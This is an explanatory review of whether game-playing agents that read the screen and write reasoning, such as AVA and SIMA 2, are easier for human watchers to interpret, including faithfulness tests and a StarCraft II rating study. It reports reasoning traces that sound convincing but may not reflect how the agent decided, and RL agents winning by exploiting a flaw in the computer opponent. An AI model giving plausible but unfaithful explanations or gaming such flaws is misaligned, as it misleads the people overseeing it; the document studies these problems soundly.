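# Whether Pixel-Based Perception and Language-Model Reasoning Make Game-Playing AI Agents More Interpretable to Human Observers

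## What does it mean for a watcher to find a game-playing agent interpretable?

A game-playing agent is a program that repeatedly observes a game and chooses an action. Many such agents are neural networks, and a person watching one play can see what it does but not why. Research on explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain these choices. More recently, developers have built agents on language models that take the screen image as input and write out reasons before acting, and they often present these agents as easier to follow. *AVA* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025), for instance, credits such agents with "more interpretable and human-aligned decision processes" than conventional ones in the strategy game StarCraft II. Whether that is right depends largely on what "interpretable" means, and researchers use the word in at least four ways.

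### Observation, decision, action

All these agents run the same basic loop, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes for reinforcement learning (RL). The agent observes a state *s*, picks an action *a* according to its policy π, receives a reward and observes the next state. Training changes the policy by trial and error until its actions collect as much reward as possible over time. Many agents estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and then take the action with the highest estimate. When such an agent pulls a unit out of a fight, it does so because its estimate for retreating was higher than its estimate for attacking, and its network contains no sentence that gives a reason.

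Agents differ in the form of their observations and in whether they output anything besides actions. Some RL networks take structured state, which is exact game data as numbers or text. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a standard testbed for multi-agent reinforcement learning (in which several units learn to act together), describes each battle with a vector that human players never see, containing unit attributes, positions and health values.

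Other RL networks take pixels as input, the same screen image that a human player sees. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained agents of this kind on the Atari game Ms. Pacman. An image encoder turns the picture into features, and the network turns the features into a value for each possible move, so the output still contains no words.

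A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text. *From Watching to Playing* (2026) describes VLM agents as reading successive screenshots and selecting keyboard or pointer actions. *Do Vision-Language-Models show human-like logical problem-solving capability* (2026), a study of puzzle games, presents this loop as an algorithm. The model receives a screenshot and returns a written thought and an action. The surrounding program carries out the action, takes a new screenshot, and adds the thought and the new screenshot to the record that the model receives on its next turn. The written thought is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Because it becomes part of the model's input, it can influence later moves, unlike a caption added after the game.

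### A claim with two halves

A VLM agent therefore differs from a structured-state network in two ways, because it works from the screen and it writes down its reasons. If watchers do find it easier to follow, either difference could be responsible, so the claim needs to be split in two. The shared-view claim is that an agent helps watchers by taking in the same picture they do, and the stated-reasons claim is that it helps them by putting its reasons into words.

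Some agents have only one of these features. The Ms. Pacman agents use pixels but no language. The Frogger agent that Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) describe in *Automated Rationale Generation* learned from a grid of symbols instead of pixels, but its actions are explained in words. The researchers used recordings of people thinking aloud as they played to train a separate network, which translated the agent's states and actions into sentences such as "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log."

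The argument for a shared view is that the watcher and the agent at least have the same objects in front of them, and anything the screen hides from one is also hidden from the other. Pixel input also allows saliency maps, which are overlays showing which parts of the image most affect an agent's choice. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025), this technique is limited to agents whose state is an image. But the watcher and the agent may interpret the same image differently. For example, where the person sees a losing fight, the network may be responding to a patch of colour in the corner.

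Stated reasons look more promising than pixel-based perception, because a network that outputs only moves gives the watcher no reasons for them. But a stated reason helps only if the watcher can use it, and it can do harm if it played no part in the agent's choice of move.

### One retreat, four meanings

Human similarity is how much an agent's play resembles a person's. It depends only on the agent's moves, so an agent can have it without explaining anything. Plausibility and faithfulness mostly concern explanations, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard statement of the difference. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, though play can be plausible in the same sense. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the decision.

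That leaves simulatability, which is how well a person can predict what the agent will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that the explainable-AI programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, defined it as a user's ability to predict a model's behaviour from its explanation. For games, it makes sense to also count predictions made without an explanation, because people learn a lot about a player just by watching.

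Suppose an agent commands a small army in an invented strategy game. An archer with very little health is holding a bridge as two swordsmen close in, and a healer stands behind the lines. The agent moves the archer back and writes: "The archer is nearly dead, so I am pulling it back to the healer." In the best case, a good player would have made the same move, the explanation is convincing, the watcher can predict that the next wounded archer will also retreat, and low health really did drive the decision. But any one of these four properties can hold without the other three.

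An agent can play like a human while giving an explanation that is neither convincing nor true to the cause of its move. For example, the archer retreats just when a good player would, but the text reads "Retreating earns gold" in a game that has no gold. The shade of the river actually triggered the move, because it happened to coincide with lost battles during training. The watcher's predictions will therefore fail as soon as the river changes colour.

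The agent could give the same sensible explanation but actually withdraw units when an invisible timer runs out, whatever their health. The archer could also jitter from side to side on its way back, which no human player would make it do. The explanation would still be plausible because it reads well, but a watcher who believed it would wrongly expect healthy archers to hold the bridge.

An agent can be simulatable and nothing else. Suppose it pulls back every unit after its third shot, even when a fourth would win the battle, and its text is the nonsense about gold. No person would play this way, but after five minutes the watcher can predict each retreat. For an example of faithfulness alone, suppose the agent withdraws a healthy archer from a fight it was winning and writes "Retreat, because the weighted sum of these 212 terms fell below 0.37", followed by all 212 terms. If this is exactly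 how it decides, the explanation is true, but it doesn't help the watcher, because nobody can do the sum before the next move and few people would find it a convincing reason to retreat.

These examples are simplified, but some real systems are built to produce plausible explanations. The Frogger sentences are post hoc rationales, produced after the action, and Ehsan and colleagues define them as text meant to sound like what a human would say in the same situation. They say that a rationale need not reveal the agent's true decision process, because they wanted explanations that were fast to produce and that non-experts could follow. That aim is fine as long as nobody mistakes a rationale for an account of how the agent decided. Milani and colleagues worry that plausible but invalid rationalisations may raise people's trust in an agent without justification. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example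 of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that reads well but is false. They suggest that this may be the worst case of all, and the same concern applies to games, because people who would discount a badly written false explanation may believe a well-written one.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so the two will always diverge on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think it is unproductive to keep showing that methods are not perfectly faithful. They would rather know how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and on which inputs. For example, an agent's text might match its decisions well in quiet positions but badly in crowded ones.

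### Ways of testing

Most papers that present a method as making an RL agent understandable have probably not checked this with users. Towers and colleagues cite a later, larger edition of the Milani survey, in which only 16 of 74 papers on explainable RL included user studies. Saulières reports a similar proportion from a bigger sample, 55 of 238. For explainable AI as a whole, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) puts the share of papers with evidence from a human evaluation at 0.7%, though that figure rests on a keyword search, which can miss studies that use other terms.

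Ratings are the most common method among those who do check. The tester shows people some play, with or without the agent's text, and asks them to score it, typically from 1 to 5. Ehsan and colleagues, for example, asked people to rate how human-like, understandable and adequately justified the Frogger rationales seemed. Ratings are the right way to measure plausibility, because plausibility is a matter of how people react, and experienced players are reasonable judges of whether play looks human.

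Ratings cannot show whether an agent is interpretable in the other two senses. A watcher who gives 5 out of 5 for "I understand this agent" may be mistaken, and the rating would not reveal it. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that such ratings measure users' opinions, not whether an explanation works, and may depend on who the raters are and how the tester phrases the question. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

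In next-action prediction, as Gyevnar and Towers formulate it, a user receives a state *s* and an explanation of the policy, and must pick the agent's action π(*s*) from the possible actions. The test is easy to mark because it has a right answer, and it suits most games, although it becomes awkward when the agent has a very large number of actions. However, someone who knows the game can often pass by naming the good move, without understanding the agent. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes a remedy from tests of other machine-learning models. Those tests balance cases the model got right with cases it got wrong, so a test based on a game would need to include positions where the agent blundered.

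Reasoning traces also tend to state the move, so a watcher can predict it without understanding the agent. Anyone who reads "I am pulling it back to the healer" can predict a retreat. *Evaluating Explainable AI* keeps the explained cases apart from the test cases for this reason, so a fair test would have the watcher read the trace for one position and predict the move in another. A stricter variant, counterfactual simulation, changes the position the watcher has just seen and asks what the agent would have done if, for example, the archer had been at full health. In both tests the score means little without a baseline, so the experiments in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) have two phases, to measure whether people predict better after seeing the explanations. Using a language model as a cheap substitute for the human predictor is risky, because *Limitations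 of Automated Simulatability* finds that such simulators can make predictions without using the explanation.

A watcher with a good score has a usable picture of the agent's behaviour, but the explanation may still be false. Jacovi and Goldberg make a related point with an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users soon learn when to trust it and do better at their task, even though the highlighted words play no part in its decisions.

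A watcher also learns little from a single move about a plan that takes thousands of them. Goal identification addresses this. The tester trains several agents in the same game with different reward functions, shows people an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and has them choose its goal from a list. Towers and colleagues used four goals in Ms. Pacman: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. Because the researchers wrote the reward function, they know the true goal and can check people's confidence against it. In their study, self-rated understanding did not track accuracy. However, the method requires someone to design and train all those agents. It also fits VLM agents less neatly, because one that plays without any training on the game has no game reward to vary, so the tester would have to vary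 its instructions instead. And a watcher who names the right goal may still not know why the agent made a particular move.

To test faithfulness, the tester edits the model's reasoning text and checks whether the decision changes accordingly. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) does this in two ways, by correcting an intermediate step that the model got wrong and by corrupting one that it got right. In the archer's case, the tester would replace "nearly dead" with "at full health" and let the model continue. If the archer still retreats, the stated reason probably didn't affect the decision. *RFEval* (2026) also requires consistency, so a trace that argues for retreat but ends in an attack fails even if editing it would change the outcome.

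Even when a decision follows the edit, the evidence is limited, because the model may only be responding to the altered text in front of it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested this on puzzles that require looking up a chain of facts. When they edited a step in the text of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the answer changed to the one the edit implied in 88.2% of cases. When they left the text alone and swapped the model's internal activations at that step, the figure was 76.9%. They recommend treating scores from text editing as upper bounds. Games are very different from lookup puzzles, so the size of the gap may not carry over, but the same caution applies. These interventions also don't involve a watcher, so the 212-term explanation would pass even though the person at the screen would still not know why the archer left.

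## How does an agent that sees the screen and reasons in words choose an action?

A written reason can influence a move only if the agent produces it before the move, so what happens between one screenshot and the next action matters. AVA and SIMA 2 choose actions in quite different ways. AVA plays short StarCraft II battles by sending a series of prompts to a general-purpose VLM with no special training on the game. SIMA 2 is a single VLM that Google DeepMind trained further on recorded gameplay so that it could play many 3D games with a keyboard and mouse.

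### One decision in AVA

*VLMs Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) first described AVA under the name VLM-Attention. In the step it calls "self-attention", the model is prompted in writing to identify the most important units. The term usually means a mechanism inside a neural network, but this step doesn't show the network's internal workings.

At each step *t* the agent receives an observation with three parts, *o*ₜ = (*I*ₜ, *T*ₜ, *U*ₜ). *I*ₜ is the screenshot, *T*ₜ is a text description of the battle, and *U*ₜ lists each visible unit's identifier, type, position, attributes and current status. The program also keeps a history of earlier states and actions, which it includes in several of the prompts.

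One battle in the paper sets two Colossi, tall walking machines whose beam burns everything along a line, against 64 Zerglings, small creatures that attack in swarms. AVA begins with a skill plan. The model receives the screenshot, the description and the history, and outputs one main tactic and some secondary ones. The paper's sample plan, "Focus Fire", is to pick the highest-priority target, then order every unit to attack it.

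Next, the model detects the units in the screenshot and gives each a position, a class and a bounding box, and the program reads the matching details from the list *U*. The model then receives this information with the plan and chooses its priority targets. In the Colossi battle, it chose Zergling_52, at grid position [2,1], which had 5 of its 35 health points left. According to Ma and colleagues, the Zergling was nearly dead and stood in a cluster, so a beam aimed at it would also burn its neighbours. The model listed two more Zerglings as secondary targets because of their threatening positions.

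The program then looks up each priority unit's type in a database of unit statistics, match-ups and professional replays. For a Marine, a basic infantry soldier, it retrieves the unit's damage per second and the enemies the unit does well against. The model turns these facts into tactical advice.

AVA also assigns roles to its own units. In a battle between mixed armies, for example, one unit attacked a weakened enemy, another targeted the enemy's healer, and a third held a position on the map. The paper describes role assignment at length, but the pseudocode has no such stage, so it is not entirely clear where in the sequence this happens.

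Finally, the program gives each friendly unit an order, one unit at a time. An attack is a pair (*i*, *j*), meaning unit *i* attacks unit *j*. A move sends a unit to a square on a 10-by-10 grid or in one of four directions, and an ability order names the ability and its target.

In the paper's examples, AVA's written reasons are about enemy targets, but its orders are for its own units. An observer can therefore read why Zergling_52 matters and still not know why one Colossus stepped back while the other fired.

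The reasons themselves can also be odd. In another battle the model picked a Marine and wrote that "this unit's low health (45/45) makes it an ideal concentrated target," but 45/45 is full health. The model may have meant that Marines have few health points compared with other units, which is true, but a quick reader would think this Marine was wounded. The reasoning about Zergling_52 sounds like a good player's, yet no VLM that Ma and colleagues tested won a game on that map.

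When Ma and colleagues removed the stage that chooses targets, AVA's win rate on one map fell from 87% to 65%, so the stage seems to matter. But this removed the choice of target as well as the reason for it, so the drop does not show that the reasons contributed anything. Every later prompt in the written pipeline also includes the screenshot again, so the model could in principle ignore what it wrote earlier and make a new decision from the picture.

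### What AVA does not read off the screen

AVA receives text as well as pixels, including the health figure of 5 out of 35 and the name Zergling_52. A human player sees a small health bar, has to click on a unit to get its exact health, and never sees an identifier. It would be hard for anyone to pick out the weakest of 64 overlapping Zerglings by eye.

AVA keeps the structured state and adds a picture and a description in words. The list *U* contains the same kinds of information as the abstract vectors in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, though Ma and colleagues present their environment as closer to human perception than that benchmark.

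This weakens the shared-view claim in AVA's case, because the agent has information that the watcher cannot see on the screen. A watcher who cannot tell the Zerglings apart might attribute the choice of Zergling_52 to luck, when the model was given the exact number. The watcher also cannot tell from the stated reason whether the model used the image, since a model with only the text could have written the same sentence about low health.

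AVA may use the picture less well than its other inputs. Ma and colleagues report that the models often missed the advantage of high ground, sometimes misidentified units, and understood space inconsistently when units stood close together. A list of coordinates and health values does little to help with these problems.

### SIMA 2: video in, one stream of text out

SIMA 2 comes much closer to seeing what a player sees. Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), calls it an "interactive gaming companion". According to the SIMA Team's technical report, also titled *SIMA 2* (2025), the agent receives video frames at 720p, an ordinary high-definition resolution, and no privileged information such as the underlying game state. Its input also includes recent frames, the user's instructions, and its own earlier reasoning and replies.

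The agent outputs only text in a fixed format. A program parses that text into key presses (96 keys are available), mouse clicks, mouse movements, replies to the user and internal reasoning. The agent chooses which of these to produce at each step, and it produces actions in chunks. So one piece of reasoning may cover a sequence of key presses, and a chunk of actions may have no reasoning of its own.

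The SIMA Team illustrate this with an instruction to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato". The agent reasoned internally that the target was the red house down the street on the right, told the user it was going there, and went. The agent's dialogue can also let a listener predict where it will walk next. In ASKA, a Viking survival game that was not in its training data, the agent said that something in the distance might be a campfire and that it would go and check.

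If an agent gets no information from inside the game, a watcher can at least check its remarks against the picture it sees. If the agent calls a bush a campfire, the watcher can see the mistake. Someone watching AVA can't check a health value that never appeared on the screen.

However, a model can talk sensibly about a game without being able to play it. Before any training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite, the small model on which SIMA 2 is built, succeeded on only 3.2% of the test tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro succeeded on 7.0%. Both models could already describe a scene and reason about it in words, but they lacked control of the keyboard and mouse. SIMA 2 learned this control mainly from recordings of people playing, which did not include the players' reasons for their actions.

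### Where the reasons come from

AVA's reasons come from the VLM's general training and from prompting it to give targets and explanations. SIMA 2's developers had to add reasons to the training data because human gameplay, as the SIMA Team put it, "does not directly contain reasoning and dialogue".

The SIMA Team collected most of the gameplay in two ways. In the simpler one, a person played freely and later described their actions in writing. They acknowledge that these descriptions are "not causally tied to the player's intent", because the players wrote them in hindsight. A player who wandered into a cave by accident might well write "explore the cave" when watching the recording.

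The other method used two people. A "Setter" watched the game and gave live instructions, and a "Solver" carried them out. The instructions came before the actions, so if the Setter said "go to the cave" and the Solver went, the instruction helped cause the action. This makes the instructions a much better record of cause and effect, but they record only what the Solver was supposed to do. They don't explain why the Setter wanted someone in the cave, or why the Solver went around the lake to get there.

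The reasoning came from a further set of training data, which the SIMA Team call bridge data because it connects actions with language. They selected a fairly small number of good recordings, each with one instruction and a sequence of actions that carried it out. Gemini Pro then wrote internal reasoning and dialogue for each recording. Training on the results taught SIMA 2 to produce similar text as it played.

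The SIMA Team describe the added text as "causally consistent" with the visible scene and the agent's behaviour. This requirement is sensible, because text that referred to something off-screen would teach the agent to make things up, but it ensures only that the text fits what happened. Gemini Pro was writing post hoc rationales for somebody else's moves. When it gave a reason for turning left, the player had already turned left, perhaps out of habit or to avoid an obstacle. Even the Frogger rationales were more closely linked to the decisions they described, because Ehsan and colleagues collected them from the people playing.

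*Apprentice* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows even more clearly that the reason written for an action can differ from its actual cause. Its agent was trained on nine browser games, using demonstrations from simple hand-designed programs that read the internal game state. A large VLM then wrote a reason and a goal for each step, based on the action and screenshots from before and after it. The prompt cast the VLM as the player and told it to "write down what was in your mind when you took its action". But a program had chosen the action. In one example, the program pressed the left arrow key because a rule in its code fired, and the VLM's sentence about a character drifting away from the nearest platform was a guess at how a player would have explained it.

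Under the same prompt, the VLM must not mention anything that only the later screenshot shows. This keeps hindsight out of the wording, so readers can easily mistake the reasons for thoughts that came before the move.

After training SIMA 2 by imitation, the SIMA Team used RL on tasks that each consist of a starting state in a game, an instruction and a function that checks for success. The agent earns a reward for completing the task or for correctly answering a question about what is in the game, and some tasks add rewards for following instructions well. They list no reward for reasoning that accurately describes how the agent chose its actions. This training should encourage reasoning that makes success more likely, but if the reasoning has no effect on success, the training is unlikely to make it more accurate or even keep it sensible.

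### Does an agent trained on reasons use them?

The training data alone can't establish whether a finished agent relies on the reasons it writes when it chooses an action. It might ignore them despite having been trained on reasons, or it might use them even if another model invented the reasons in its training data.

Suppose that *x* is everything the agent receives, *r* is its written reason and *a* is its action. A model that writes the reason first produces the pair with probability

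*p*(*r*, *a* | *x*) = *p*(*r* | *x*) × *p*(*a* | *x*, *r*).

A model that acts first produces it with probability

*p*(*a*, *r* | *x*) = *p*(*a* | *x*) × *p*(*r* | *x*, *a*).

If the agent writes its action *a* before its reason *r*, the action's probability given the input *x* is *p*(*a* | *x*). This does not depend on *r*, so the reason cannot have influenced the move, even if it sounds convincing. If the agent writes the reason first, the network can use it to choose the action, but may not. If *p*(*a* | *x*, *r*) is the same for every *r*, replacing the reason with an unrelated sentence would not have changed the move.

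An agent trained on bridge data may or may not use its written reasoning to choose actions. Both the reasons and the actions in the data fit the scene, so a network can learn one route from the picture to the key presses and another from the picture to the sentences. The two will agree most of the time because they start from the same picture. The network could also learn to pass information through the sentence. In the tomato example, writing "red" might help it connect an unusual instruction with a house on the screen. The SIMA Team say that the agent can change its behaviour by conditioning on its reasoning, and the example fits that description. It would also fit an agent that had worked out the colour internally and wrote the sentence without using it to act. Editing "red" to "blue" and seeing where the agent walks would be a better test.

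Zhou and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B, in three ways. It succeeded in 23.1% of attempts when trained on actions alone, 33.1% when trained to write the reason and goal before the action, and 43.3% when trained to write them after the action. In play, the third version stops writing as soon as it has produced the action, so it never writes its reasons.

Training an agent on written reasons can improve its play even if it does not use reasons when it plays. This is probably because learning to write "the platform is on the left" trains the network to detect where the platform is, which also helps the part that picks the action. So an improvement from training on reasons is not evidence that the agent now thinks in words before it moves.

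The reason-first agent's result is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues suggest that writing the reason first can lead the agent to a worse action. If so, its reasons did affect its moves. But the order of the text also changes what the network learns during training, and this alone could account for the difference. The results also vary by game. In Pac-Man the reason-first agent did better than the action-first one (50% against 35%), and in Chrome Dino, a simple jumping game, the agent trained on actions alone did best. Each per-game figure comes from 40 attempts, so the smaller differences may be noise.

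### What a watcher could read, and when

Most of the text these agents produce does not appear in the game, so observers see it only if someone displays it next to the game screen or saves it for later.

AVA generates a lot of text: a plan, a list of targets with reasons, tactical advice and a set of orders. Ma and colleagues measured about 2.3 seconds per step with GPT-4o, but the agent is designed to make two decisions per second. If the game kept running, more than four decision points would pass while the model worked on one. In the pseudocode, the game advances only once the orders are ready, so the two decisions per second presumably refer to game time.

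AVA's reasons are more useful for studying a battle afterwards than for following it as it plays, because someone watching the recording at normal speed has only half a second for each decision. The model can output up to 1,024 tokens per decision, or roughly 750 words, which would take about three minutes to read. Actual outputs may be far shorter, but even one sentence is too much to read in half a second, and a battle that runs to the five-minute limit contains 600 decisions.

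SIMA 2 has to respond while the user is playing alongside it, so its developers chose a small model and limited how much of the past it takes in. The user can read its replies as they come, and its internal reasoning too if the interface shows it. Because its memory is short, a plan the agent stated some minutes ago may no longer be part of its input, and a watcher who remembers the plan may still expect the agent to follow it.

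*Acting by Intent, Reacting by Sight* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) deals with the delay by splitting the agent in two. In this system, ViCoR, a slow model explores, plans and writes short instructions for recurring situations. In Doodle Jump, where a character bounces up a stack of platforms, one instruction is to steer towards a solid green platform. A simple detector identifies when the situation occurs, partly by estimating the time to contact, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which it approaches. The detector then calls the same VLM with its reasoning switched off. This fast branch uses the instruction and a small section of the screen to pick an action or do nothing.

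At its high-effort setting, ViCoR's slow model took 25.65 seconds per call on average, and its fast branch took 1.67 seconds. In a timing study on six action games, the fast branch handled 78.2% of the actions. Most of the actions an observer sees therefore follow an earlier instruction, with no new reasoning behind them.

This may be less of a loss than it sounds, because a standing instruction to steer towards solid green platforms applies to many future moves, and an observer who has read it can predict some of them. A reason given after a single jump is much less useful. But the instruction does not explain why the agent goes left when there are two green platforms.

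| Agent | What a watcher could read | When it becomes available |
|---|---|---|
| AVA | Plan, targets with reasons, advice, orders | Before each action, at about 2.3 seconds per step with GPT-4o |
| SIMA 2 | Replies to the user, and internal reasoning if the interface shows it | During play, at some steps only |
| ViCoR, slow model | Reasoning, notes and standing instructions | About 26 seconds per call at high effort, 7 at low effort |
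| ViCoR, fast branch | The standing instruction and the chosen action | The instruction beforehand, the action after about 1.7 seconds |
| Apprentice | The action only | The reasons exist only in training |

Whether the game pauses while the model works matters as much as the model's speed. Zhou and Zhang tested ViCoR both ways. When the game pauses, an observer can read the model's reason while the scene it describes is still on the screen, but if the game runs on for 26 seconds, the obstacle mentioned in the text may be gone before the text appears.

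### Agents that write programs

Several agents from late 2026 avoid the delay by writing code that plays the game. *From Watching to Playing* describes one that starts from pixels. It detects the objects on the screen, follows them from frame to frame, and records how they move after each action. From these records it builds a program that predicts what will happen next. A controller then tries out sequences of actions in this program and carries out the one it selects. It does this without calling the language model again, so there is no reasoning trace during play.

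In *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026), a vision-language model plays a game briefly, then writes one function that turns a frame into facts about the game and another that decides what to do with those facts. When the agent loses, the researchers can check whether it misread the screen or read it correctly and chose badly. These errors are harder to tell apart with only a screenshot and a paragraph of reasoning, because a sentence about a nearly dead archer might reflect a misread screen or faulty reasoning.

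Code is also a more faithful explanation of an action than a reasoning trace. If the program contains a rule to retreat when health falls below 10, and the rule runs, then that rule is why the unit retreated. But the program does not show why the model chose 10, and a long program may be no easier to follow than the 212-term sum.

In the longest run of this kind, four agents wrote programs that controlled their characters through a software library (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*). Claudel (2026), in *Des agents IA de Google DeepMind ont bouclé Minecraft en 27 heures*, points out that the agents neither saw the screen nor pressed any keys. They beat the game's final boss after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

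Researchers could follow the run on a live dashboard, but the agents wrote 2,783 programs, about one every 35 seconds, which is faster than most people could read and understand them. The agents also sent 229 chat messages, about one every seven minutes. A person can easily keep up with the messages, but the agents wrote about twelve programs for every message.

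## What did StarCraft II players of different skill say when they compared such an agent with a conventional one?

Observers without time to read an agent's text can still judge its play. Ma and colleagues asked StarCraft II players, ranging from a professional to a novice, to score recordings of battles. AVA played some of the battles, and agents trained with multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) played the others. The study appeared in July 2026 in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a companion volume to the association's annual conference. In the abstract, they list interpretability as one of the ways the two kinds of agent differ.

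The players gave AVA much higher scores. But they were scoring how the play looked, and they never saw AVA's reasons.

### Ten replays and three scales

Each participant watched ten replays in random order, five from each kind of agent, and nobody told them which kind they were watching. They gave scores from 1 to 5 on three scales.

Higher scores on the bug exploitation scale mean less exploitation, and a 5 means that the agent did not exploit the game at all. Ma and colleagues had in mind a particular flaw in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), where the computer opponent attacks only the place where its enemy started and stops if the enemy moves out of range. An agent that discovers this by trial and error can win by standing where the opponent won't follow, a tactic that would not work against a person.

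On the reasoning coherence scale, a 5 means the agent's decisions were perfectly logical. Raters considered whether it used knowledge of the game, such as which units beat which, and whether it positioned its units and picked its targets well. On the human similarity scale, a 5 means completely human-like play, including techniques such as hit-and-run attacks and combining unit types.

The paper reports seven participants but lists eight: one professional, two players in the Master league, one each from the lower Diamond, Platinum and Gold leagues, one novice and one spectator. The results table also includes eight people, grouped as three experts, three mid-tier players and two novices, one of whom is the spectator. Eight is probably right, because weighting the groups by these sizes reproduces five of the six overall averages in the table, while counting only one novice reproduces two.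 The table also labels the two Master players as Grandmasters, a higher league.

### The scores

| Group | Bug exploitation, MARL / AVA | Reasoning coherence, MARL / AVA | Human similarity, MARL / AVA | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (3) | 1.3 / 5.0 | 2.0 / 4.3 | 1.0 / 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Mid-tier (3) | 2.0 / 3.7 | 2.0 / 4.7 | 1.3 / 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Novice and spectator (2) | 2.5 / 4.0 | 2.5 / 3.5 | 3.0 / 4.0 | 1.2 |
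| Everyone | 1.9 / 4.3 | 2.1 / 4.3 | 1.7 / 4.5 | 2.5 |

The last column is the average of the three differences between AVA's and MARL's scores. For the experts, the differences are 3.7, 2.3 and 3.7, and their average of 3.2 is close to the maximum of 4 on a 1-to-5 scale. All three experts must have given MARL a 1 for human similarity and AVA a 5 for avoiding bugs, since the averages were exactly 1.0 and 5.0.

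The experts also liked some of AVA's tactics. They pointed out that its Immortals, which are good against armour, attacked heavily armoured targets, that its Siege Tanks concentrated their fire on Banelings, which explode among groups of soldiers, and that its Marines used hit-and-run attacks. A StarCraft player can see these tactics on the screen without any explanation.

The gap between AVA's and MARL's scores is about 2.1 points smaller in the novice group than among the experts, because the novices scored MARL about 1.2 points higher and AVA about 0.8 points lower. People may need to know the game well to notice that the MARL agents play strangely. Someone who has never played may not know that the opponent should have chased the agent's army. But people who are unsure also tend to choose scores near the middle, which would shrink the gap even if the novices had noticed nothing. Their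 score of 3.0 for MARL's human similarity fits either explanation.

Some scores did not rise or fall steadily with skill. Experts gave AVA 5.0 for its use of bugs, the novice group gave it 4.0 and mid-tier players gave it 3.7. If all three groups watched the same replays, some players were wrong about whether AVA was exploiting the game.

The three scales also overlap. An agent that runs to a corner because the opponent won't follow it there will get a low score for bug exploitation and probably for human similarity. It may also lose points for coherence, although going to the corner is logical if the aim is to win. One strange habit could therefore explain much of the gap on all three scales.

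### Moves without reasons

As Ma and colleagues describe the study, participants watched replays of the games, which do not include AVA's written reasoning. The experts' score of 4.3 for "reasoning coherence" therefore means that AVA's moves made sense to people who know the game well, whatever its written reasoning said.

At most, the study offers evidence on whether an agent that reasons in words makes moves that look more sensible. It does not test whether the agent's stated reasons help someone watching.

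Showing the reasons would have made it hard to keep raters from knowing which agent they were watching, because only AVA writes any. A separate network, like the one Ehsan and colleagues trained for Frogger, could generate post hoc rationales for the MARL agents. Raters could then score AVA and the MARL agents with and without text. If the text raised AVA's score more than the MARL agents', this would suggest that AVA's own reasons had helped, although they might simply be better written.

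The study directly covers one of the four meanings of "interpretable", human similarity, and covers plausibility to the extent that play can be plausible. It does not cover simulatability, because participants did not have to predict moves, or faithfulness, because there was no explanation to check. No scale required participants to say why an agent had made a particular move.

The agents with the lower ratings could even have done better on a prediction test. According to Ma and colleagues, the MARL agents often fixated on particular positions on the map. This is unlike human play, but an expert could probably predict it after two or three replays. AVA's choice of target may depend on small differences in health among a crowd of enemies, which are much harder to anticipate.

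An earlier version of the paper describes AVA's decisions as "intuitive and interpretable even to non-expert observers". But the two non-experts in the study saw the smallest difference between the agents and gave AVA its lowest coherence score, 3.5. They may have found its decisions easy to understand, but the study didn't measure that.

### Many differences at once

Even as a study of how play looks, the comparison cannot show why AVA did better, because the agents differed in several ways. For example, AVA receives exact unit data as well as the screenshot. If the experts liked how it picked off weak enemies, that behavior could come more from the health values in the data than from the screenshot.

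AVA also had no training on the game, so it had no chance to discover that the computer opponent gives up the chase. It probably plays in ways that people write about. This lack of training may explain its good score for avoiding bugs, and a VLM that learned by trial and error might learn the same tricks as the MARL agents.

The agents also differed in skill. On the basic map, where three Marines fight three Marines, AVA won 81% of its battles with GPT-4o and between 75% and 79% with the three other models Ma and colleagues tried. None of the MARL agents they trained in their own environment, AVACraft, won more than 27.1%. Effective play tends to look purposeful, and a losing army often looks confused, so raters may have mistaken good play for human-like play. A study could separate the two by showing raters only winning battles from each agent.

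The 27.1% is not a fair measure of what MARL can achieve. The published abstract gives 1 million training steps for this result, while an appendix lists 5 million, so it is unclear how long the agents trained. Their reward also depended only on whether they won or lost the whole battle, which makes learning hard.

AVA's results depend heavily on the map. With Qwen-VL-Plus, it won 75% of its battles on its two best maps, but it averaged only 20.4% over twelve maps and never won on five of them. Five replays from the easy maps would have looked very different from five replays of defeats. But AVA's skill cannot fully explain the experts' praise, because one of the battles with Siege Tanks and Banelings, the sort of play they praised, is on a map where AVA won only a quarter of the time with this model.

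The MARL agents in the replays may also have differed from the ones that AVACraft trained. The earlier version of the paper links to a video of MARL agents and criticises their behaviour on two maps, "corridor" and "3s5z_vs_4s6z". The second name is probably a mistake for 3s5z_vs_3s6z, which is listed with corridor on D4MARL's reference page for the benchmark, *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC)*. Neither map is among AVACraft's 21.

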